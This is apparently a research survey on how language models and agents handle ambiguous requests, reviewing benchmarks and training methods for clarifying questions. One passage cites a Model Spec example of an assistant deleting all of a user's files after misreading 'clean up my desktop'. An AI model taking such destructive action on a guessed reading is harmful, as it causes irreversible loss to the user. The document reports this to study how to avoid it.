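Instructions that get a model to choose can also affect what it chooses. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Anthropic's Opus refused to choose 74 out of 720 times through the company's programming interface, but never through its subscription command-line tool. Adding a system prompt typical of coding agents made Opus choose every time, but also changed the pattern of choices for both Opus and a second model, Sonnet.

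A model may also respond differently to a follow-up than to the same request in a new conversation, because the follow-up comes after an earlier answer. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, gave eight models 604 stories about ambiguous social encounters. The models first listed possible explanations, then received three more requests for shorter or clearer answers, with no new facts. Their final answers expressed more certainty than the answers they gave when they received the last request directly. Fong and colleagues suggest that the models may take repeated requests as a sign that the user dislikes uncertainty.

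Some controls would help show how much the follow-up question itself affects X's choice. Testers could ask the same question after X's 80 single-reading answers and count how often X switches. They could also vary the order of the two readings, as Marcuzzi and colleagues did with their options, and repeat the forced choice in a new conversation. If the results disagree, the 58% is one estimate among several, and the original bounds are safer to use.

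### Scoring a stated assumption

An answer that states its assumption names the reading it adopts, so no choice is missing and the bounds don't apply. The table compares two simple scores with the losses assumed earlier for item 1 on a screen.

| Response | Score by reading adopted | Score by disclosure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent answer, intended reading | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stated assumption, intended reading | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
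| Stated assumption, other reading | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Silent answer, other reading | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If only the adopted reading counts, a disclosed wrong guess scores the same as an undisclosed one. If only disclosure counts, a disclosed wrong guess scores the same as a disclosed right guess, and better than an undisclosed right answer. The loss of 0.45 for a disclosed wrong guess is between these extremes, but it assumes that 80% of users notice the mistake. At the 18% rate from Skantze's spoken system, the loss would be 0.88.

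Published benchmarks differ in whether they penalize or favor hedged answers. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, lists "I will assume the data is sorted" as a clarification failure, alongside silent guessing. *It Depends* gives full credit to every clarifying question and to any hedge that mentions at least one possible meaning, but requires a plain answer to cover both meanings.

The second rule can make an improvement look larger than it is. In *It Depends*, training raised the share of "correct" responses from Llama 3.1 8B from 13% to 96%. Meanwhile, plain answers fell from 92% of responses to 4%, and nearly all the rest were questions or hedges, which the rule credits almost automatically. If only responses that mention every fitting meaning and no others are counted, the share rose from about 4% to 41%, which is still a large gain.

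Averages for each type of response can also mislead. Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and measured how much the agents' reports got worse. In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook a gap when it is small and easy to fill, and mention it when the intended meaning is uncertain, so the result doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. A fair test would have the agent answer the same questions with and without stating its assumption.

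### Answers with a note, and labellers who disagree

Some answers lead with one reading and mention the other in passing, as in "Sales came to 120 units (134 over the past thirty days)." A labeller could call this a February answer or a multi-reading answer. Suppose 10 of X's 20 multi-reading answers lead with the intended reading, 6 lead with the literal one, and 4 treat both equally. Counting the leading reading as the adopted one changes X's totals to 60 intended, 36 literal and 4 undecided. The range for X's share of intended readings shrinks from 50–70% to 60–64%, and X can no longer fall behind Y.

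The order of the readings may mean little, since a model might list them chronologically. It is better to record which reading comes first and which others appear, and to let readers choose the scoring rule. Kashif and colleagues similarly recommend putting answers that begin with a disclaimer in a separate category from refusals and ordinary answers.

Labelling mistakes also affect the rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why the direction of the error depends on the true rate. Let θ be the true share of intended readings, and let *q*₁ and *q*₀ be the chances that the labeller correctly recognises an intended and a literal reading. The expected reported share is

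*q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

Suppose *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.7. A true rate of 50% then appears as 60%, and a true rate of 60% appears as 66%, so a ten-point difference between two models shrinks to six. A true rate of 90% appears as 84%. If one model's answers are harder to label, perhaps because they contain more notes, labeling errors can make two models with the same true rate appear different.

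Small details of a labelling program can also distort a comparison. Kashif and colleagues' program searched for phrases such as "I can't", but at first it missed 20 refusals in one dataset because they contained a curly apostrophe. This made the North Korean refusal rate appear to be 1.15 times the American one, when the correct ratio was 1.76.

High agreement on a response's type doesn't show which reading the response adopted. In *It Depends*, a model and a person agreed on the type of 98% of 500 English responses, and Wen and colleagues report similarly close agreement on 192 responses. The model and the person in *It Depends* also agreed 97.8% of the time on which candidates a response mentioned, but a response can mention a reading without adopting it.

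When two labellers can't agree on which reading an answer adopts, the item can count as undecided. If they disagree about three of X's intended answers and two of its literal ones, X's range widens from 50–70% to 47–72%.

### A report that survives these choices

Publishing a benchmark's counts before combining them can avoid most of these problems. The next table splits the earlier totals for X and Y into silent answers and stated assumptions.

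| Response | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Silent answer, intended reading | 40 | 58 |
| Silent answer, literal reading | 20 | 38 |
| Stated assumption, intended reading | 10 | 2 |
| Stated assumption, literal reading | 10 | 2 |
| Multi-reading answer | 20 | 0 |
| Clarifying question | 0 | 0 |
| Range for the intended reading | 50–70% | 60% |

Any clarifying questions would widen the range just as multi-reading answers do, because neither adopts a single reading. Results from a forced-choice follow-up belong in a separate row, so that they don't replace the model's first response.

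Readers can use these counts to calculate the average loss under different assumptions. The values below extend those assumed for item 1 on a screen, where *k* is the loss assigned to a multi-reading answer and *d* is the chance that a user notices a wrong stated assumption. Another assumption is that every multi-reading answer gives the right result for both readings.

| Setting | X, loss per item | Y, loss per item |
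|---|---|---|
| Short answer on a screen (*k* = 0.1, *d* = 0.8) | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Same, but users seldom notice (*d* = 0.18) | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Voice (*k* = 0.5, *d* = 0.8) | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Two copies of a long document (*k* = 0.8, *d* = 0.8) | 0.41 | 0.39 |

X does better unless a multi-reading answer is at least 0.72 times as bad as a silent wrong one, which may be true of a request like item 2. The bounds don't show which model prefers the intended reading more often, but it can still be clear which one serves users better in a given setting.

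Several recent evaluations already publish part of such a report. For each agent, benchmark and kind of missing detail, Wen and colleagues give the percentages of responses that ask, assume or show no awareness. Marcuzzi and colleagues report how often models choose the neutral option, separately from their other choices.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models used as graders change their verdicts when the grading instructions are reworded. It lists refusals and unreadable outputs separately for each model and task. When Claude Sonnet judged which of two passages was more relevant, 25% of its outputs were refusals and another 22% were unreadable, compared with none and 1% when it judged factual accuracy. The main analysis leaves out results from graders that too often contradicted themselves on identical prompts, but the paper also reports averages that include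 them. For ratings of summary coherence, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points without those results and by 15.8 with them.

The full scheme derives from these practices and the statistics of missing data. None of these evaluations tests whether the scheme would change a published ranking of models on literal and intended readings.

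## What do current models do, and can training change it?

Unless told otherwise, most models answer an ambiguous request as though it were clear. Su and Cardie gave ten models two tests on their 1,000 AmbigQA questions, running each test with and without Wikipedia passages about the question. In the first test, they asked each model to answer the question directly, and GPT-5 nano labelled each response. In the second, they defined ambiguity, asked whether the question was ambiguous, and told the model to list the readings if it was.

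The table shows results for six of the models without the passages. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the first two columns and is 50% for a model that guesses.

| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Balanced accuracy | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 59% | 0.5% | 0% |
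| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 62% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 51% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 54% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 62% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 55% | 0.5% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 labeled three quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous but requested clarification for only 0.3% of them. No model requested it for more than 4.9%. Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous without showing it.

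But the models seem to be worse at detecting ambiguity than this suggests. GPT-4.1 also called about half of the clear questions ambiguous, and balanced accuracy was between 51% and 62% for all ten models. Even when questions had been reworded to have only one reading, GPT-4.1 called 52% of them ambiguous and GPT-4o 65%. Much of the apparent recognition may just be a tendency to answer "ambiguous" when the prompt raises the possibility. If GPT-4o asked about everything it called ambiguous, it would interrupt users on 62% of clear questions.

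Su and Cardie report that 80–95% of responses only answered, with no refusal or clarifying question. The real share is probably higher, because GPT-5 nano labelled the responses inconsistently. It labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as containing a refusal. By those labels, at least 99.2% only answered, but the published figure is 91.7%.

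"Only answered" also includes answers that state an assumption or cover several readings, because these had no label of their own. The study therefore shows how rarely these models ask, but not how often they choose one reading without saying so. The instruction to answer directly also discouraged questions.

### The effect of supplied passages

Adding the Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones, but it made clarifying questions even rarer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from asking for clarification on 2.3% of ambiguous questions to 0.3%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 4.9% to 2.4%.

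When asked to judge ambiguity, six of the ten models recognised fewer ambiguous questions with the passages than without them. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question can be answered. That may be right, but some models also judged ambiguity more accurately overall. With the passages, GPT-4o recognised 62% of the ambiguous questions, down from 80%, but correctly judged 64% of the clear ones, up from 38%, so its balanced accuracy rose from 59% to 63%.

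Passages can supply facts the model lacked, but they rarely reveal what the user meant. For the question about Louisville's basketball championships, a passage covering both teams would show that there are two answers, but not whether the user meant the men's team or the women's.

### What research agents do

Su and Cardie's models are old by late 2026 standards. Wen and colleagues tested newer systems, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. To learn what people omit, they studied three junior researchers who reworded their questions until a research agent gave a satisfactory report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. The researchers most often left out the scope, such as a period or population (45% of these cases), followed by precise technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

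Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions. The table shows what the agents did when all three kinds were missing. Each cell gives the percentages of responses that asked a clarifying question, stated an assumption, or showed no awareness of a gap.

| Benchmark | DR Tulu-8B | GPT-5.4 with tools | Tongyi-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 0.2 / 12.6 / 87.2 | 18.1 / 7.6 / 74.3 | 1.2 / 6.0 / 92.8 |
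| ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0 / 12.9 / 86.1 | 12.9 / 13.9 / 73.1 | 0.5 / 15.5 / 84.0 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 / 51.0 / 48.0 | 12.6 / 32.6 / 54.7 | 2.0 / 18.0 / 80.0 |

GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions far more often than the other two agents, which both run on small models trained for research. It also asked more when the user's question left out more information. It asked at most 2.1% of the time when only the user's preferences were missing. DR Tulu almost never asked, but its public version doesn't accept follow-up messages, so a user couldn't have replied.

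Scores for how well the reports met the original request fell by 26% to 65% when all three kinds of detail were missing. Citation accuracy did not fall significantly, so a user could receive a well-sourced report on the wrong subject. One question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

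Sometimes the missing detail made no difference. When a question about methotrexate for eczema no longer specified moderate-to-severe cases, the report still covered them and kept its perfect score. A response that doesn't acknowledge a gap may therefore be sensible. Wen and colleagues give these percentages only for incomplete questions, so we don't know how often GPT-5.4 would interrupt someone whose question was complete.

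### What OpenAI's rules recommend

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guideline-level rules of the February 2025 version. A guideline is a default that context can override.

The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also treats misunderstanding as a safety risk. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants and ask "as appropriate". This fits the earlier deletion example, where asking was best even though the model was 98% sure of what the user meant. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update to the Spec on 18 August 2026 and mention no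 change to the advice on clarifying questions.

Neither rule specifies how likely or how serious a mistake must be before a question is worthwhile. This leaves room for judgement but makes the rules hard to test. GPT-5.4's rate of 13–18% could be too low or about right, depending on how many of the gaps mattered.

A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour either. OpenAI's post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target to train towards and says that the company's models don't yet follow it perfectly.

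### Why training may favour guessing

Companies often train models on human preferences. Annotators rank several possible replies to a conversation, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this procedure discourages questions because annotators judge only the next turn. For item 1, "Total the sales for last month", an annotator would compare "Sales came to 120 units" with "Do you mean February, or the past thirty days?" The first looks complete, but the benefit of the second appears only after the user replies.

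Their remedy is to let the conversation continue before anyone judges it. People could provide these two-turn labels, but Zhang and colleagues simulated them:

1. A model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer to the same request.
2. The program creates one simulated user for each accepted answer in the dataset.
3. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question, and a model then gives a final answer.
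4. Each of the seven original responses is scored by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted.
5. Training favours the response with the higher score. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Item 1 would have two users, one wanting 120 and the other 134. The direct answer "120 units" satisfies one user and scores 0.5. A question scores 1 and wins if it leads to the right total for both users. If the model misreads one of the replies, the question also scores 0.5, and the direct answer wins under the tie rule.

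Only the tie rule accounts for the user's time. A question would beat a direct answer if it helped one more user in a hundred, even if it annoyed the other ninety-nine. The labels also give every accepted answer the same weight, even when it relies on a reading that hardly anyone means. For item 2, "Replace every 'he' with 'they' in this letter", a dataset that listed both readings would teach the model to ask, although asking was the worst response under the losses assumed earlier.

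### Results of the two-turn labels

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models that are now old. The table shows F1, which compares the answers a system gave to all the simulated users with the accepted answers. In the "one-turn" row, an existing model of human preferences chooses among clarifying questions.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
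| Always asks, imitating examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, one-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, two-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, two-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Two-turn labels beat one-turn preferences by 4.4 to 5.6 points, the gain of about 5% that the paper reports. The comparison shows that judging questions by their results helps a model write better ones. It doesn't test the suspicion that annotators prefer a complete guess to a question, because the one-turn preference model only ranked questions against each other here.

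Clarifying questions helped almost as much when the original question was already clear. For Llama 3, always asking with two-turn labels scored 12.5 points higher than direct answers on ambiguous questions and 11.7 points higher on clear ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that questions can help a model recover the right answer even to a clear request. But their simulated user had the expected answer when writing its reply. The program rejected replies that contained the answer itself, but hints could still get through. A real user who didn't know the answer couldn't give such hints, so the gain might be smaller.

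The evidence that the models learned *when* to ask is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that their method made these decisions 3% more accurately than existing methods. They measured whether the model answers directly when the request is clear and its direct answer would be correct. With Llama 2, the new method scored 61.9%, compared with 60.1% and 57.7% for two existing methods and 55.4% for choosing at random.

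When tested instead on whether it asked about the questions that people had labelled ambiguous, the new method scored 53.7%, hardly better than random choice at 52.1%, while one of the existing methods reached 59.0%. Matching these labels isn't necessarily the right goal, because a clarifying question doesn't help if the model still can't answer after the reply. Even so, choosing when to ask raised F1 by only 0.9 points over asking the same number of questions at random.

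Later work addressed two limits of this method: its models could ask a question or give one answer but couldn't cover several readings, and its labels recorded only which response was better. Saparina and Lapata's IntentRL, described earlier, trains models to list readings but not to ask. Berant and colleagues combined asking, giving one answer and covering several readings in one system.

### Training a model to follow stated penalties

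Berant and colleagues let the assistant give one answer, give several answers, or ask a question first. A simulated user replies to any question and then takes its final answer from whatever the assistant says. The reward for the conversation is

reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the assistant's answer).

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures word overlap with the correct answer. The prompt states α and β, so the same model can learn to ask often when the penalty for questions is small and to write briefly when the penalty for words is large. In training, α is 0, 2 or 20 and β is 0.1, 0.7 or 5. The assistant may ask at most one question.

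Suppose both readings of item 1 are equally likely. "120 units" has two words, and an answer with both labelled totals has eight. The average rewards would be:

| Situation | One answer | Question, then answer | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty for questions, large for words (α = 2, β = 5) | 40 | **88** | 60 |
| Large penalty for questions, small for words (α = 20, β = 0.1) | 49.8 | 79.8 | **99.2** |
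| Both penalties large (α = 20, β = 5) | 40 | **70** | 60 |
| Both penalties large, and the model gets only 30% of totals right | **5** | 0 | −10 |

The last row shows that whether a question is worth asking depends partly on what the assistant knows. If the assistant will probably get the total wrong even after learning the period, asking about the period wastes the user's time.

Training works by self-play, in which two copies of a model talk to each other. Both start as Gemma 2 9B, and only the assistant changes. For each request, the program does the following:

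1. It runs many conversations with different hidden readings and penalties.
2. It groups them by the assistant's actions. There are four possible sequences, because the assistant can give one or several answers, either at once or after a question.
3. For each pair of penalties, it finds the sequence with the highest average reward across all the readings.
4. It trains the assistant on the best conversation with that sequence for each reading.

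The whole process runs three times. The averaging in step 3 prevents the assistant from learning from lucky guesses. An answer of "120 units" gets a high reward whenever the hidden reading is February, but its average over both readings is much lower. In a test with one round of training on AmbigQA, skipping this step lowered the reward on ambiguous questions from 2.0 to −11.5.

### How well the trained model responded

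The table shows how often the trained model and two Gemini models asked questions or gave several answers on AmbigQA. The Gemini models had no special training for the task and received only the prompt.

| Model | Asks: α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 | Several answers: β = 0.1 | β = 0.7 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% | 28.9% | 14.6% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% | 24.4% | 22.0% | 25.3% |
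| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% | 67.4% | 64.9% | 58.1% |

The trained model asked less often as the penalty for questions rose, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked twice as often. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted in the right direction to both penalties without training, though less sharply. It still gave several answers 58% of the time when the penalty was 5 points per word, enough for ten extra words to cancel half the reward for a perfect answer.

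On ambiguous questions, the trained model had a reward of 6.6, against −15.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −19.9 for Gemini 3 Flash. The Gemini models gave more accurate answers, with F1 scores of 24.0 and 30.6 against 19.9 for the trained model, but lost points for long answers and badly timed questions. On clear questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest reward of the three, at 51.8, compared with 31.4 for the trained model.

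Much of the trained model's gain on AmbigQA came from learning to answer in a better format. Gemma's reward on ambiguous questions was 1.3 when it always answered directly, 3.6 after training only on direct answers, and 6.6 after learning all the actions. On clear questions, the full method did about as well as training only on direct answers (31.4 and 31.0).

The gain was larger on PACIFIC, a collection of financial conversations where the assistant can find the answer in a document. On ambiguous questions, the trained model scored 54.3, against 45.5 for always asking and 42.4 for always answering directly. Its F1 was also higher, at 65.7 against 62.7 for always asking. Clarifying questions seem to help more when the model can use the reply.

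The model makes many mistakes on individual requests that the average rates don't show. Berant and colleagues estimated the best sequence of actions for each request and checked whether the model changed its behaviour when the best sequence changed. When α rose from 0 to 20, the trained model made the right change in 45% of these cases on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. When β rose from 0.1 to 5, it did so in only 9% and 14%.

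The trained model also responded sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. But somebody has to set the penalties, and a user is unlikely to know whether an extra question should lose the model 2 points or 20. Berant and colleagues leave inferring the penalties from users' behaviour to future work.

### Rewarding the decision and the question separately

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (September 2026) introduces CIGAsk, a training method that gives separate rewards for the accuracy of the final answer, for asking a useful question, and for asking it at the right time.

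The first reward measures how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it. The information gain is

gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply).

Suppose the reply "the past thirty days" raises the estimated probability of 134 from 0.4 to 0.8. The gain is log 2, or about 0.69, and multiplying it by the weight of 0.3 gives a reward of about 0.21. A reply that leaves the probability unchanged gives a reward of zero. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' labels, this reward measures how much a question helped, even if the final answer was wrong.

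The second reward depends on the dataset's label for the request:

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Asking earns 0.6 more than not asking when the request is ambiguous, and 0.3 less when it is clear. Failing to ask a needed question therefore loses twice as much reward as asking a needless one, so this reward alone favours asking whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one third.

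The next table shows what happened on PACIFIC when Qwen2.5-7B was trained without one or both of these rewards.

| Rewards besides accuracy | F1 | F1 when the model asked | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Useful reply only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Right time only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
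| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The reward for timing affects how often the model asks far more than the reward for a useful reply does. The reward for a useful reply mainly improves the answers that follow, although combining it with the timing reward also leads to more questions of both kinds. Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

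Using a frozen copy of the model to score the questions also helped. When the model being trained scored its own questions, F1 fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests.

The model trained with the full method still asks many needless questions. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so if the test set has the same mix, roughly 61% of the model's questions concerned clear requests. Gemma 2 9B, trained with the same method, asked questions in response to 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. With the same mix, about 17% of its questions would be needless. The starting model evidently has a large effect on over-asking, even when the rewards are identical.

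### Small models and simulated users

The models trained in these three studies have at most 9 billion parameters. The results show that training can change how small models respond to ambiguity, but not that the same methods would improve the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini 3 Flash already responded to the penalties to some extent from the prompt alone, so a stronger model may have less to gain from training. It might also need fewer training examples.

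The simulated user affects what a model learns. The CIGAsk experiments normally used GPT-4o as the user. Replacing it with Qwen2.5-7B made little difference, but with Qwen2.5-3B, F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.677 and the rate of asking about ambiguous requests fell from 87.3% to 46.2%. In a check of eight cases, the 3B user's reply fitted its hidden reading only once. For example, when the hidden reading was the change from the first quarter to the second and the model asked "Which period?", the user replied "Fiscal Year 2019", which made a sensible question look useless.

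Even reliable simulated users are more cooperative than many people. Berant and colleagues' training also treats all the readings of a request as equally likely, which favours asking clarifying questions, as it does in RegretBench. Gains made with simulated users can carry over to real users, as in M R and colleagues' study of image requests, but nobody tested the models in this section's three training studies with real users.

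A model trained to recognise ambiguity in one kind of request may not recognise it in another. After training on PACIFIC, the CIGAsk model asked for clarification on 9.4% of questions from Natural Questions, the collection behind AmbigQA. The paper presents this low rate as evidence that the model doesn't ask too much. But AmbigQA's annotators found more than half of that collection ambiguous, so by their labels the model must have missed most of the questions that needed clarification.

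## How are questions scored when the model is carrying out a task?

Suppose the user in item 1 instead tells an agent, "Build last month's sales report and email it to the regional managers." Giving both totals on a screen took one extra line, but here the agent would have to build two reports, and managers who received both might not know which to use. A question is also more disruptive, because the user has probably turned to other work. If the agent assumes the wrong period, nobody may notice until the report goes out, and most of the work will then have to be redone.

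The agent can also look for the answer, since earlier reports may show which period the company uses. A benchmark therefore shouldn't reward a question about a missing detail if the answer wouldn't change the result, or if the agent could have found it by opening a file.

### Which questions does the agent need to ask?

In an experiment reported in *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took clear tasks from three agent benchmarks and deleted one or two details from each. TheAgentCompany simulates office work, SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software, and MCP-Atlas tests the use of online tools. For example, one office task asks for a payroll spreadsheet and names the attendance file, the pay rates and the columns. The altered version leaves out the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings.

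Agents then attempted each altered task several times, and the results determined its label:

- *Outcome-critical*: every attempt fails.
- *Divergent*: some attempts succeed, and the results vary.
- *Benign*: the attempts reliably succeed.

If every attempt completes a different but sensible task, the variant is dropped. For example, "Find me all users" is a sensible request even if the original specified an age range. The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign variants. A variant is usually labelled benign if agents can find the missing detail by listing a folder, so the label takes account of what they can look up.

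The label also depends on which agents made the attempts. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the 31 outcome-critical variants without asking anything. GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 and all 69 of the others, which is the pattern to expect if the labels came from its own attempts. If they did, part of its improvement from 69% to 91% when it could ask is an artefact, because it would probably have solved some of the 31 on another try without help.

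*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It removes details from half of the tasks and counts only those as needing a question. The other half provide clear tasks for comparison, but removing details doesn't always make a question necessary. One altered household task is "put a mug somewhere", which an agent can do without asking anything.

*ClarEval* uses only unclear items. GPT-4o rewrote each of 750 programming problems three times, once leaving out the goal, once leaving out technical requirements, and once replacing a precise term with a vague one. Each of the 2,250 resulting items comes with a list of the information the agent's questions should recover.

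Vague wording may do more harm than an obvious gap. In a trial by Pu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of tasks when a detail was deleted but 19.2% when a phrase such as "the file" replaced it. They suggest that agents notice a gap more easily. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post on two studies of coding agents, reports similar results from *ClarEval*. Without clarification, the success rate was 6.7% with vague terms and about 10% with missing goals or requirements, compared with 89% for clarified tasks.

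DiscoBench, the search benchmark in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, divides 211 research questions into checkpoints, 463 of which are labeled ambiguous, for instance because several films fit a description. Clarifying questions are needed at these checkpoints and unnecessary elsewhere.

### What a question costs

Success rates usually include no penalty for asking questions, so Pu and colleagues separately report the improvement in success divided by the number of questions. The table shows the inverse, the number of questions each model asked per extra task solved. It covers 100 altered MCP-Atlas tasks with three attempts each, and a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

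| Model | Full instructions | Details missing, can't ask | Details missing, can ask | Questions per extra task solved | Over-clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 7 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 15 | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 6 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 6 | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 7 | 8% |

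The last column shows the share of attempts with questions in which a language model judge found over-clarification. An agent over-clarifies when it repeats a question, asks about something the instructions already state, or asks at least three questions for little benefit. The judge separately labels questions as lazy if the agent could have found the information by exploring.

The average gain per question doesn't show that additional questions add less. In another experiment, the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 how busy the user was. When the user was a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions and its score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. With the original prompt, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points, and with a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The 80 extra questions it asked the supervisor, compared with the original prompt, added about 0.03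 points each, while the 124 it asked the executive added about 0.13 each.

The descriptions of the user changed what the model believed about the downsides of asking, but the score didn't account for those downsides. Every agent's prompt also included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to ask for missing details, so the models might ask less in ordinary use.

*ClarEval* measures *average turns to clarify*, the average turn at which the agent settled each detail it recovered. GPT-5-Coder scored 1.49 and Qwen2.5-Coder 2.40, where lower is better. Details that the agent never recovers don't count, so an agent that settles one detail out of five in the first turn and misses the other four gets a perfect 1. The measure is therefore useful only alongside the share of details recovered, which was 95% for GPT-5-Coder.

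Counting turns also means that a model isn't penalized more for putting ten questions in one message than for asking one. The judge in *LHAW*, however, treats combining several questions in a message as a fault. It found faults in question quality in 97% of GPT-5.2's attempts with questions, and combined questions were the most common fault across models. A busy user might well prefer one message with three questions to three interruptions, though.

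Neither benchmark gives credit for stating an assumption. *ClarEval* lists doing so as a failure to clarify, and the *LHAW* judge may label it "false confidence".

### Searching again instead of asking

DiscoBench tests whether an agent stops searching and asks at the right time. Across nine models, agents passed 56.5% of ambiguous checkpoints when they guessed directly, 51.9% when they guessed after heavy searching, and 93.4% when they searched and then asked.

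Eight of the nine models did worse when they searched heavily than when they guessed directly, but often by only a few points. Agents probably search longest at the hardest checkpoints, so the searching may not have caused the failures. Still, a search can show that four films fit the description without revealing which one the user meant. The simulated user's reply contains a clue that singles out the right film, so a high pass rate after asking is unsurprising.

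An agent can also pass a checkpoint by guessing correctly, so DiscoBench also scores whether it asked in the right places. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 0.81 questions per task, although the average task has 2.2 ambiguous checkpoints. Adding a warning about possible ambiguity to the prompt raised this to 1.40, and the share of tasks with a correct final answer rose from 40.8% to 53.1%. With the same warning, Claude Opus 4.7 went from 0.58 questions per task to 1.05, but its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%.

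Knowing when to ask and asking well seem to be separate skills. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but about 95% of those questions were well aimed. Its final accuracy was 12.3%, the lowest of the 11 models.

### When the answer arrives

A good question can still come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this by switching off the tool for asking in 84 of the *LHAW* variants and inserting the missing detail at a fixed point in the run. A typical message read, "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON."

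They expected the value of an answer to fall as the agent commits to an approach. In their notation, *C*(*t*) is the share of the actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing detail, and

value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

If six of an agent's first ten actions used the wrong period, at most 40% of the answer's original value would remain. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions.

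The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, averaged over the models. A *goal* detail specifies what to produce, and an *input* detail specifies which data or file to use.

| Missing detail | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
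| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

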